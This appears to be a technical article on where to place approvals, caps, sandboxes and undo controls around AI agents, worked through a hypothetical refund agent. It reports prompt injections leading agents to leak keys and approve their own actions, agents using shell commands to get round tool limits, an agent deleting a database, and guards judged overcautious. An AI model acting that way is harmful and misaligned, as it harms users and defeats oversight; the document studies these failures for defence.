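For the refund agent, p is 0.005 and a is $0.50. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, c is 0.8, and asking pays when L is greater than 0.50 / (0.005 × 0.8), or $125. A check on a $40 refund saves 16 cents on average and costs 50 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. On a $300 refund it saves $1.20.

The threshold applies to the loss, which may differ from the amount refunded. If the shop usually recovered 40% of the money from mistaken refunds, it would lose only 60 cents of each dollar and could let refunds of up to about $208 through unchecked. Actions that are easier to reverse therefore have a lower L. L is higher when an action affects more people, involves more sensitive data or harms outsiders, while unclear authorisation increases p. Putting a dollar figure on a disclosed address is awkward, but even a rough guess shows whether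 the loss is nearer to $5 or $5,000.

### Where the threshold fails

The $125 threshold is less precise than it looks, mostly because nobody knows p very well. The refund agent's 0.5% is both an assumption and an average. If errors clustered as in the earlier example, the threshold would be about $16 for the 10 unusual runs a day and $560 for the rest. A single $125 threshold would lead to too few checks on the unusual runs, where mistakes are common, and too many on the rest.

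A bigger problem with p is that 0.5% leaves out errors carried over from earlier reads. If all 12 reads come before the refund and any error in them spoils it, the chance of a wrong refund rises to about 6.3% and the threshold falls to about $10. The true chance is probably between 0.5% and 6.3%, since some wrong reads don't affect the payment. The reviewer's catch rate is also uncertain. If it were 40% instead of 80%, with p still at 0.5%, the threshold would double to $250.

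The rule is least useful for catastrophic losses. Suppose that deleting the shop's whole database would cost $1 million. Asking for approval is then worth the cost if the chance of a wrong deletion is more than about 1 in 1.6 million. The shop couldn't measure such a small chance from its own records, because at 2,000 calls a day the agent would take 800 days to make 1.6 million calls of any kind. An average is also a poor guide for a business that one such loss would close. The shop should leave these actions out of the calculation and block them, or always require approval if the agent needs them. Blocking is safer, because a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong deletions still approves one in five.

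Small losses pose a different problem because they can add up without triggering a check. If a misread returns policy led to 100 wrong refunds of $40 in a day, the shop would lose $4,000. The formula treats each refund separately, even though the errors share a cause. If such a day came once every 200 days, the long-run error rate would still be 0.5%, so the risk would be hard to see in the average. A customer who knew the threshold could also split a $300 claim into three. Cumulative caps, which limit the total over a period, address both problems better than a lower threshold would.

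The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing a correct refund and the customer's wait for an answer. It is still useful as a first estimate, because the shop has to state its assumptions about errors and reviewers to use it.

### Fixed categories and a model's judgement

Few developers have reliable values for p or L, so working schemes mostly use categories. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses three factors to decide how much real-time monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. Handling sensitive financial data is high-stakes, for example, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. Persistent memory and a free choice of tools count as broad affordances, which make failures more likely to build up unnoticed.

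The refund agent would score high on all three factors. It handles personal and financial data and chooses its own sequence of tools. It also makes payments, overwrites records and sends messages, all of which Partnership on AI lists as irreversible. The high score is a good reason to monitor the agent as a whole, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of its calls to check. Under Partnership on AI's categories, correcting a delivery address and making a $500 payment are both irreversible, even though the address is much easier to restore. The categories are meant as illustrations, so a developer would have to refine them.

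Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code for a user, sorts individual actions instead. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that relies on the developer giving each type of action one of three labels in advance. The guard asks the user about actions labelled always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and allows those labelled never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. Clicking a button may be irreversible, depending on the button, so a language model reads the proposed action and the history and decides whether to ask.

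The model's instructions largely match the factors above. It must require approval if the action could affect safety or security, would be hard to undo, touches privacy or important data, or could affect other people. In uncertain cases, it should request approval. The instructions don't explicitly require it to check that the user authorised this particular target, although its input includes the history, so it might detect a mismatch. Combining fixed labels with a model is sensible because the labels take almost no computation to apply and the model only has to judge the ambiguous actions.

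Users found Magentic-UI's guard somewhat overcautious. Of the 12 people who tried the system, six thought it shouldn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, since the item can easily be removed. They supported approval for payments, sending emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Hour-long sessions with 12 people are too limited to settle how often a guard should ask for approval, but the users' view of the cart fits the rule of ranking actions by possible harm, since adding an item could do almost none.

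Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake login pages and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded with the default protections on. With the protections off, prompt injections caused the agent to leak private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The approval page therefore has to be inaccessible to the agent, because approval is no safeguard if the agent can grant it.

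The result doesn't show how accurate the guard is, because Magentic-UI also isolated the agent from the user's files and gave it a separate browser with no saved logins. In one scenario, the agent printed the system's environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys, and it exposed none only because it was isolated. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and don't report how often the judging model was wrong about ambiguous actions.

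Another of their tests suggests that a few well-chosen interruptions can be valuable. On GAIA, a simulated user with hints about each task raised the completion rate from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from the 18% of tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer. The interruptions were requests for help with a task, so the test provides little evidence about stopping harmful actions.

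The same instructions would probably lead the model to require approval for every refund and email the refund agent sends, since they name purchases and emails as examples. The 300 approvals a day would take two and a half hours and cost $150. They would catch more mistakes than the $125 threshold, but most of the time would be spent on routine messages.

### Ranking by whether an inverse exists

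A third approach is to check only whether another action can reverse a call, instead of judging how harmful the call is. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written map of a company's tools. For each tool that changes something, the map lists how the change could be undone. POLAR searches the map before the call runs and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough way to undo it.

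| Relation in the map | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | The author's confidence, up to 1 |
| The action can be undone while a stated condition holds | The author's confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some cost | The author's confidence, reduced by the cost |
| The action uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
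| The action has an effect outside the system, such as a sent email | 0 |

A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the author is 95% confident that a rebooking can offset a changed flight and assigns the extra fee a cost of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.855, so POLAR allows the call. Anyone can see why a call was blocked and correct the map if it is wrong. But the score measures only recoverability, so a reversible change to a million records can score 1, while sending a harmless receipt scores 0 because it can't be undone.

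Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average reward, the benchmark's score for handling a task correctly, was higher with the gate in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse.

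POLAR did badly in retail, the domain closest to the refund agent. With gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One small model's slight gain disappeared when the researchers compared only matching runs. Retail probably suffered because POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it treated as outside effects. These are often what the customer has asked for, so a refund agent behind this gate would be unable to do its main job.

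Even the airline gains may have little to do with the map. In a separate test with one small model, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's map contained none, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full map. Presumably some airline tasks are best handled by changing nothing, and blocking a weak agent's changes also prevents wrong ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm and that nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

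The map is useful even to an organization that never installs such a gate. Asking what would reverse each tool's actions, what that would take, and under what conditions it would work reveals missing undo functions before an accident happens. The map works better as one input to a decision than as a veto. An action that can't be reversed may deserve a person's attention, but the customer's request and the size of the loss should count too.

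### The refund agent's actions in order

The table ranks the refund agent's actions from least to most harmful, and adds some actions that a broad credential might allow.

| Action | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | Nothing changes, but a misreading can affect many refunds | Run |
| Read a message, customer record or order | The wrong record misleads later calls, and the data is personal | Run, limited to records the case needs |
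| Change one customer or order record | The shop can restore the old value if it kept it | Run and keep the old value |
| Email the customer who wrote in | Nobody can recall it, but it affects one person | Run if the address matches the complaint |
| Refund with a possible loss of up to $125 | Recovery depends on the customer | Run, subject to a cumulative cap |
| Refund with a possible loss above $125 | As above, with more money at risk | Ask |
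| Email customer details to any other address | It may disclose personal data to a stranger | Ask |
| Change many records, delete data or alter permissions | One call could affect the whole shop | Block |

Read-only actions rank low in the table, but a refund should rank higher when the customer search before it was ambiguous. By the earlier calculation, the shop should ask about refunds above roughly $16 in unusual cases. Two customers with similar names are a warning sign that a program can easily detect.

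Some writes also belong higher than the table puts them. A change to a delivery address can be reversed until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but after that the shop may have to send a second kettle. The harness can account for this by checking the order's status before it ranks the change.

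## Where in the chain to place a checkpoint

Ranking the calls shows which ones could do serious harm, but the best place to stop a run may be several calls earlier. In the mix-up between Anna and Anne Lind, a check at the customer search would have had to detect an ambiguous match. A check at the refund could have compared the payment with the complaint, but by then Anne's record was already wrong.

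Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has singled out, such as purchases above a set amount. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) counts payments and "sending communications" as irreversible. If the shop followed this literally, a person would have to approve every email and refund. IMDA offers the categories as options, so the shop still has to choose among them. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the ministry (MDDI), presents checkpoints as a way to hold people accountable. This differs from catching errors, because a person can be accountable for an approval even if they had no chance of spotting the mistake.

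In the report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite IMDA's four categories with approval, but this is not independent support because an IMDA official sat on the steering committee.

In practice, a developer has seven main places to choose from.

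| Place | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | Before its first call, the agent proposes to refund a kettle and reply |
| First use of a new credential | It tries a warehouse password from an old email |
| Data or authority crossing a trust boundary | It is about to send order details to an outside address |
| Handoff to another agent | It passes a damaged delivery to an agent that claims money from couriers |
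| Last step before an irreversible action | It requests a $300 refund |
| Jump in volume | It requests a second refund in a run that normally has one |
| After the run | A program compares the day's refunds with the complaints |

### Approving the plan

A misunderstood request is easiest to fix when a reviewer catches it in the plan, because the agent hasn't acted yet. Summer Yue, for example, could have stopped her email agent's clean-up if the software had waited for her answer to its plan. This pause is easy to add in the plan-and-execute pattern, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes. One agent splits the task into subtasks and others carry them out, so a reviewer can read the plan before any tool runs. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit plans as well as reject them. Users reject plans more often than single actions, which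 may mean they read plans more carefully.

But a plan can't reveal mistakes that depend on later results. "Find the order, check the policy, refund the customer and reply" is a correct plan for Anna's complaint, but the agent can follow it exactly and still pay Anne. At PocketOS, the deletion became part of the work only after the agent ran into a credential error, so a person reading the original plan would probably have found nothing wrong. The harness should ask for approval again when the agent departs from an approved plan. To detect this, it needs a plan that it can compare with the agent's calls, such as a list of tools and targets.

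### New access, trust boundaries and handoffs

The first use of a credential that the task did not start with is a good place for a checkpoint, because it is rare in normal work and easy to recognise. The refund agent uses the same mailbox, record and payment credentials every day, so this check would almost never interrupt it. At PocketOS, it would have stopped the agent before the deletion request without anyone having to judge how dangerous the request was. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has a similar rule. According to IMDA's case study, it verifies a newly connected MCP server at first use and afterwards applies rules that allow, ask or deny. A first-use check misses the misuse of a familiar credential and servers that become dangerous later.

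The harness can't make this check if the agent can read a token from a file and send it by some other route. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, would keep the agent's own credentials away from the model. The harness would hold a token that expires with the task and works only with a cryptographic key that the model never receives. This protects the shop's tokens, but not a password that an employee left in an email. To guard against misuse of such a password, the shop would also have to limit which systems the agent can reach over the network.

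A trust boundary separates the systems or data that the agent may rely on for its task from everything outside them. Customers' messages come from outside, so the refund agent reads untrusted text in every run, and a human check on incoming messages would stop all 100 runs a day. Outgoing data is a better place for a check, especially once the agent has read something private. Silverlock proposes a mechanism for this called the Trust Ratchet. When a run requests protected data, the harness first removes the run's access to certain destinations, and it shows the data to the model only after every control has confirmed the change. Nobody can restore the lost access during that run.

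Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. Once the agent reads the report, it can no longer contact the processor's support desk. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness rejects the call and the network separately blocks a direct connection, without anyone having to notice the attempt.

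The case is hypothetical, and Silverlock reports no tests. Silverlock also concedes that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, and that broad restrictions would block harmless work. The refund agent illustrates the first problem, because it must be able to contact customers and so could still send one customer's address to another.

When one agent hands a task to another, it can pass on authority as well as data. A check at the handoff should compare the delegated task with the user's original request and confirm that the second agent gets only the permissions it needs. A second check when the work comes back can keep a false result out of the first agent's history. Claude Code runs such handoff checks automatically. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for oversight. IMDA recommends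 fixed message formats so that fewer unintended instructions pass between agents. Neither measure would help if the refund agent passed on Anne's customer number in a correctly formatted message.

Agents that serve several people are harder to check. Silverlock describes an agent that works for Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, the answer can disclose the data even though no credential has changed. Silverlock does not think developers can yet solve this problem end to end. A company can keep each person's work separate, but then the agent loses much of the shared context that makes it useful to a team.

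### Irreversible actions, jumps in volume and checks after the run

A single checkpoint usually works best just before an irreversible action, as with Anne's refund. By then, any earlier mistake that affects the action has already happened, but the main harm hasn't. The reviewer can also see the final amount and recipient. The request has to include the evidence, because a reviewer who sees only "Refund $300 for this order?" can't tell that someone else sent the complaint. But a checkpoint this late can't prevent the agent from disclosing private data earlier in the run.

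A check on volume catches many small actions with a common cause. A program can count the actions, so no one needs to be involved until the agent reaches the limit. Choosing what to count is the difficult part. A daily count would miss a misread returns policy, because 100 refunds is a normal total for a day, even if all of them are wrong. A count per run would catch an agent that refunded the same order twice, but someone would discover the misread policy only by comparing the refunds with the returned goods.

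That comparison is a check after the run, so it can't prevent the harm from that run, but it can use records from several systems at once. A nightly program could compare the sender of each complaint with the recipient of each refund and find Anna's case within a day. The records should come from the harness and the services, because the model's own account of a run may be wrong. Silverlock would also use these records to propose removing permissions that many successful runs never needed. A person would decide, and any change would apply only to later tasks. Silverlock warns against widening permissions just because the system keeps refusing a request, since an attacker could repeat the request until it looked routine.

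Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible, but rare errors take a long time to measure. If the refund agent makes an error in 0.5% of its refund calls, it still has a 61% chance of making a day's 100 calls without one. A day or two without errors is therefore weak evidence for removing a check.

### How often to check a long run

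An agent may work for hours without triggering one of these checks, so long runs also need checks at regular intervals. Let k be the number of actions between checks and C the cost of one check. Let λ be the chance that an action starts an error, and h the harm from each action the error affects before the next check finds it.

Checking costs C/k per action. An error is equally likely to start anywhere in the interval, so on average it affects about half of the k actions, and the expected harm per action is λhk/2. The total cost per action is

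C/k + λhk/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/k² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

k = √(2C/(λh))

For the refund agent, C is $0.50 and λ is 0.005. If each affected action does $2 of harm (another assumption), the best interval is √(1/0.01), or 10 actions.

| Actions between checks | Cost of checking, per action | Expected harm, per action | Total |
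|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | 0.5¢ | 50.5¢ |
| 5 | 10¢ | 2.5¢ | 12.5¢ |
| 10 | 5¢ | 5¢ | 10¢ |
| 20 | 2.5¢ | 10¢ | 12.5¢ |
| 50 | 1¢ | 25¢ | 26¢ |

Nobody knows λ or h very precisely, but the interval doesn't need to be exact. Halving or doubling it adds only a quarter to the total, and because of the square root, a true error rate four times as high would reduce the best interval only from 10 to 5.

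The formula also assumes that every check finds the error. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, some continue into the next interval, and the best spacing falls to about eight actions. Reviewing 10 actions will probably take longer than reviewing one, but if each action adds the same amount of time, the added time per action is the same for every interval and the best k doesn't change.

A more important assumption is that the harm continues until a check stops it. The refund agent's runs end after 20 calls, and a confusion between two customers usually ends with the run. A check after call 20 would then protect no later calls, so the shop would need only one periodic check, after call 10. By the same arithmetic, this would reduce the expected cost of a run from $2.00, all of it harm, to $1.50, with $1.00 in harm and $0.50 for the check. The full schedule suits agents that work for hours or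 keep an error in memory from one run to the next.

In 1974, John Young derived a formula of the same form for long computations that might crash. The best interval between snapshots is √(2 × time to save a snapshot × average time between failures). The time to save corresponds to C, and frequent failures shorten the interval just as a high λ does. But a wrong refund is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like a success. And after a crash, the computer can redo the lost work from the last snapshot, whereas restoring the shop's database doesn't bring the refunded money back.

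Irreversible steps therefore need their own check, however often the regular checks happen. Suppose a person checks the run after calls 10 and 20, and the agent pays the refund at call 18. At the first check, the agent hasn't yet settled the amount and recipient, and by the second, the money has gone. Checking every five calls would have the same problem. The formula also doesn't describe this loss, because it comes all at once instead of building up at $2 per action.

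### What one approval should cover

A checkpoint is only as precise as the approval that lets the agent past it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 prompt people for approval during a run, 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write policies.

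Most systems that ask for approval do so for each command or call. This is precise but tiring, because one request to rework a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. The most common remedy is an "always allow" button. Each click permanently widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found few systems that show users how much they have already allowed. Approving a whole session saves even more time, but the user does so before knowing what the agent will do.

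Approving actions in batches or as a plan is a compromise. Batch approval works well if the reviewer can see every item, for instance ten address corrections with the old and new values side by side. "Fix the addresses" is too vague to approve, because the agent could later add an eleventh. Approving a plan settles the general approach but leaves open details that nobody knows yet. Devin, a coding agent, therefore asks for approval of the plan and again for the finished code changes. A refund agent could also ask twice, first for the plan and then before issuing the refund.

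Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they treat the wide use of human approval as large-scale evidence that it works. An approval prompt is easy to build and shifts responsibility to the user, so companies might choose it even if it caught few errors. Their survey also relied on public documentation, which rarely shows how well a control performs.

For consequential actions, the approval should cover one exact operation, including its arguments and target. In Silverlock's design, the harness freezes the complete request before authorisation and then executes it unchanged. Otherwise, an agent could obtain approval for one refund and send another with a different order number. The token standard that Silverlock recommends doesn't prevent this, because it ties each request to its method and web address but not to its body, where the refund amount would normally be. The approval should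 also expire, because circumstances change. An employee may pay a refund by hand while it waits for approval, so the harness should check the order again before it sends the money.

Approving a pattern of commands is riskier than approving one command. In an example from Tencent, a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation. A later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file. A rule that compared only the opening words would let it run, but Tencent's CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

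### Deny first, then allow, then ask

People should see only the requests that rules can't settle. Huang and Zhou describe a common order for this, which they call an approval gate:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions through.
3. A person decides on everything else.

The order of the rules matters because they overlap. The shop might allow changes to order records and deny any call that changes more than 50 of them. If the allow rule came first, a call that changed 10,000 records would pass. Putting the deny rules first also prevents a tired reviewer from approving such a call.

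Allow rules can remove most approval prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, ran without approval. Skipping approval is safe only if the sandbox contains the damage. Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and impact, and note that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain. They describe the gate as a design pattern and don't measure how many errors it stops.

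Developers also have to decide what happens to an action that no rule covers. Huang and Zhou's gate sends it to a person. Silverlock would deny it, and would ask people only about high-risk actions that the task's permissions already include. Denial suits the refund agent, which does the same job every day and has little reason to try anything new. A coding agent does more varied work and would probably fail too often under that rule. When no reviewer is available, both kinds of agent should follow IMDA's advice to deny by default, because a checkpoint that lets the action through after a timeout only delays it.

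### Why a written instruction is not enforcement

Developers can write a rule such as "Never refund more than $125 without approval" as a sentence in the agent's prompt, a condition in the harness or a limit at the payment service. Network controls usually can't apply this rule, but they can restrict where the agent sends requests.

| Layer | What it can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing by itself, since it only influences the model | The model loses, misreads or disregards the instruction |
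| Harness | The tool, its arguments and the history of the run | The agent finds a route around the harness |
| Network | The destination and sometimes the type of request | Encryption hides the amount and recipient |
| Receiving service | The final request and the service's own records | A valid request lacks the context that would show it is wrong |

The model reads a written instruction as text, alongside customers' messages and tool results. It often follows the instruction, but nothing stops the call when it doesn't. Yue's instruction to wait disappeared when the software shortened the conversation, and an attacker can plant text that contradicts a rule. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 14 production policy layers depend on the model to obey written rules, which they consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". They add that ordinary users get the weakest protection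 because they mostly write rules in plain language, while the stronger layers require configuration or code.

IMDA likewise prefers fixed rules in the system around the agent, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent should never write to a database, the developer can give it read-only access instead of telling it not to write. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, where a model may judge better than a rule. The harness can still enforce that judgement if a separate model makes it and the harness blocks the calls that model rejects.

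Using several layers helps because they fail in different ways. If a fault in the harness lets a request through, the network may still block its destination. But Silverlock warns that the two layers may depend on the same policy system, so they should refuse requests whenever that system is unavailable. An outside MCP server is another gap, because the shop's harness controls the call to the server but not what the server does next.

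Some rules can be part of the credential. In IMDA's case study of Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director issues a payroll agent with a new credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. IMDA gives no test results, but the design has an advantage over putting the limits in a prompt, because no argument or planted message can raise the maximum.

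The refund agent's $125 rule belongs in the harness, which has both the complaint and the proposed payment. The payment service should also have its own maximum, in case a request reaches it by another route.

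## Limits, delays and undo

A refund limit at the payment service works without anyone reviewing each refund. Limits like this are crude because they stop harmless actions along with harmful ones, but they need no one's attention until an agent reaches them. Delays and undo functions also apply to every action of a given type. Delays give the shop time to find a mistake, and undo functions let the shop reverse it.

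| Control | What triggers it | What happens next | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credential | A call outside its scope or after its expiry | The service refuses the call | The wrong call is within scope |
| Sandbox | A command tries to reach something outside | The operating system blocks it | The damage is inside, or the user reruns the command without the sandbox |
| Cap on amount, count or rate | The running total reaches the limit | The harness holds further calls | The mistake stays under the limit |
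| Small first batch | The agent requests many changes at once | Only a few go through before a check | Those few contain no error |
| Automatic cut-off | Repeated errors or timeouts | The harness blocks the tool for a while | The harmful calls succeed, so none counts as an error |
| Waiting period | A request to delete or pay | The request waits in a queue, where staff can cancel it | Nobody looks at the queue |

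### Narrow credentials and sandboxes

A credential should be narrow, and it should also expire when the run ends. Expiry does little to stop a fast mistake, but it would have made the old token at PocketOS useless by the time the agent found it.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever credentials it has. Sandboxes suit coding agents, which run commands whose effects are hard to predict from their text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and compared six coding tools. Three tools left the sandbox off by default, two turned it on but offered to rerun failed commands outside it, and one had no sandbox.

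A sandbox that was too strict or too loose was a cause in 41 of the 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked tests and program builds, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to switch it off. Others allowed the work but also let the agent delete the project's files. In 77 reports, agents got around limits on their built-in tools by using shell commands. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print it from the command line. Filters on command text have a similar weakness, since a rule that blocks the standard delete command doesn't catch a line of Python that deletes the same file.

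A sandbox is less useful for the refund agent, because the agent's most harmful actions happen at outside services. The sandbox can keep the agent away from the shop's other files and from unknown addresses, but it has to let the agent issue refunds and send emails.

### How much access agent defences leave open

A program can narrow access further by deciding which calls each task needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unnecessary access such defences leave open. Security tests usually count successful attacks, so they mostly miss harmful calls that no attacker happened to try. Ajar presents a defence with calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow.

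In one task, an agent must read a landlord's notice and raise the scheduled rent payment, payment 7, to 1,200. A harmful call could use the same tool to redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to an attacker's account. A list of permitted tools can't allow the first call and block the second, just as permission to issue refunds covers both Anna's order and Anne's.

Ajar weights each unnecessary call by its possible harm. A reversible read counts 1, a reversible action that affects someone else counts 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user counts 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money counts 27. Leakage is the total weight of the unnecessary calls that the defence allows, divided by the total weight of the unnecessary calls it was offered. If a defence is offered five unnecessary reads and one unnecessary transfer, their total weight is 32. A defence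 that allows only the reads leaks 5/32, or 16%, while one that allows only the transfer leaks 27/32, or 84%.

Sharma and colleagues built 3,551 different calls from 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office work. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 made the defences' decisions.

| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
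|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | Predicts the user's decision on each call | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Writes rules for each task and updates them during the run | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | Writes rules once for each task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Judges each call with a model | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

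For comparison, a list of each task's permitted tools leaked 35.5%, while rules written from the known solution, with exact arguments, leaked only 0.2%. All five defences fell between these two, so they allowed a good deal of access that no task needed. Low leakage didn't require a large drop in completed tasks, though. Progent and AC4A leaked nearly the same amount, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent.

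Progent did well partly because it narrows permissions as the agent learns more. Freezing its initial rules raised leakage from 10.3% to 16.1% but hardly changed the share of necessary calls it allowed. The refund agent's harness could similarly restrict the refund permission to one order, up to the price paid, once the agent has found that order. This would prevent a bulk refund, but if the agent had found Anne's order by mistake, the narrower permission would still let it refund that order.

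The order of the top four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. The figures also measure access that an attacker could use, not attacks that succeeded.

Developers can also train a model to request less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalised it for using more authority than each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts in which the model finished the task but exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on a smaller test. Tu and Tu say that such training doesn't replace permission gates or sandboxes. At a rate of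 0.79%, an agent that runs 100 times a day would exceed its authority at least once on more than half of all days.

### A daily cap on refunds

An agent can make some mistakes using only the access its task requires, and a cap limits how often it can repeat them. Suppose the refund agent's refunds average $40, so the 100 it issues on a normal day total $4,000. The shop sets a daily cap of $6,000. One day the agent misreads the returns policy and starts to refund all 3,000 open orders.

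| | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold of $125 only | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| With the daily cap | 150 | $6,000 |
| With the daily cap, after $2,000 of correct refunds | 100 | $4,000 |

The $125 threshold stops none of these refunds because each is for $40. The cap stops them after 150, however convincing each one looks. If nobody investigates, the agent can lose another $6,000 the next day, so reaching the cap should alert someone and keep refunds on hold until that person responds. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can also issue up to $12,000 in refunds within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours prevents this.

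The total has to cover all runs, and the harness has to reserve the money before it sends a refund. Otherwise, if the total stood at $5,950, two runs could each check it, find room for a $40 refund and together exceed the cap.

A daily cap, like a daily count, won't catch an agent that has misread a policy if the day's total is normal. Narrower caps can catch some of the mistakes that stay under the daily cap. A weekly limit of $125 per customer would stop the second of three $100 refunds to a customer who had split a $300 claim. A limit per product might reveal that the agent was refunding every kettle.

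A rate limit gives people time to react. With a limit of 10 refunds an hour, the agent could lose no more than $800 in two hours, even if it tried to send one every second. Refunds normally average about four an hour, so the limit would rarely delay a genuine one.

But caps can also delay legitimate refunds. After a product recall, hundreds of customers may deserve refunds on the same day. Someone could also use up the cap by submitting false claims early in the morning, and honest customers would have to wait. The shop therefore needs a way for staff, but not the agent, to raise the limit.

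### Small batches, cut-offs and waiting periods

A small first batch gives the shop a chance to find a mistake before the agent repeats it thousands of times. A post on EngX, a website for engineers, recommends limits on the size and speed of changes, and warns that the first few actions in a bulk update may look fine. A small batch will probably expose a rule that is broadly wrong, but it may miss rare exceptions. If a misread policy makes 30% of refunds wrong, a batch of 10 has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%.

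EngX also recommends a rehearsed safe mode, in which the agent can still summarise and draft but can't send or change anything. A cut-off automatically restricts a tool in a similar way. In an example from Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, the software blocks a tool when half of its calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, then tests it again after 30 seconds. This keeps retries from overloading a service that is already struggling.

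These thresholds would need adjusting for the refund agent. It issues one refund about every 14 minutes, so a one-minute window would rarely contain more than one, and a single failure could count as a 100% error rate. Counting consecutive failures makes more sense. A bigger problem is that a refund to the wrong customer goes through without an error, so it never counts as a failure.

AWS also recommends giving an agent alternative tools for when one fails. This is sensible during an outage but dangerous when a service has refused permission, because it encourages the agent to look for a way around the refusal. The harness should refer refusals to a person, and could also end a run after, say, three of them.

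A waiting period puts time between a request and its effect. Railway, for example, now allows 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The shop could hold each refund until the nightly program has compared it with the complaint, and staff could then cancel Anne's before any money moved. The shop would also have to hold the emails, or Anna would read about a refund that had been cancelled.

This can delay customers by up to a day. The wait helps only if a person or program examines the queue and the agent can't shorten the wait. Deletion needs a similar safeguard, because a waiting period doesn't protect files if the agent can both move them to the bin and empty it.

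### Snapshots and staged changes

Recovery often fails when nobody has prepared for it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in 29%. People are probably more likely to post about serious losses, so the share of permanent losses among all mistakes may be lower. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so the shop can't count on it to start the repair.

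The simplest way to prepare for undoing an agent's actions is to take a snapshot before it starts. Restoring the snapshot can erase later work, and the snapshot has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. Git offers limited protection, because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent could delete and doesn't track files outside the project.

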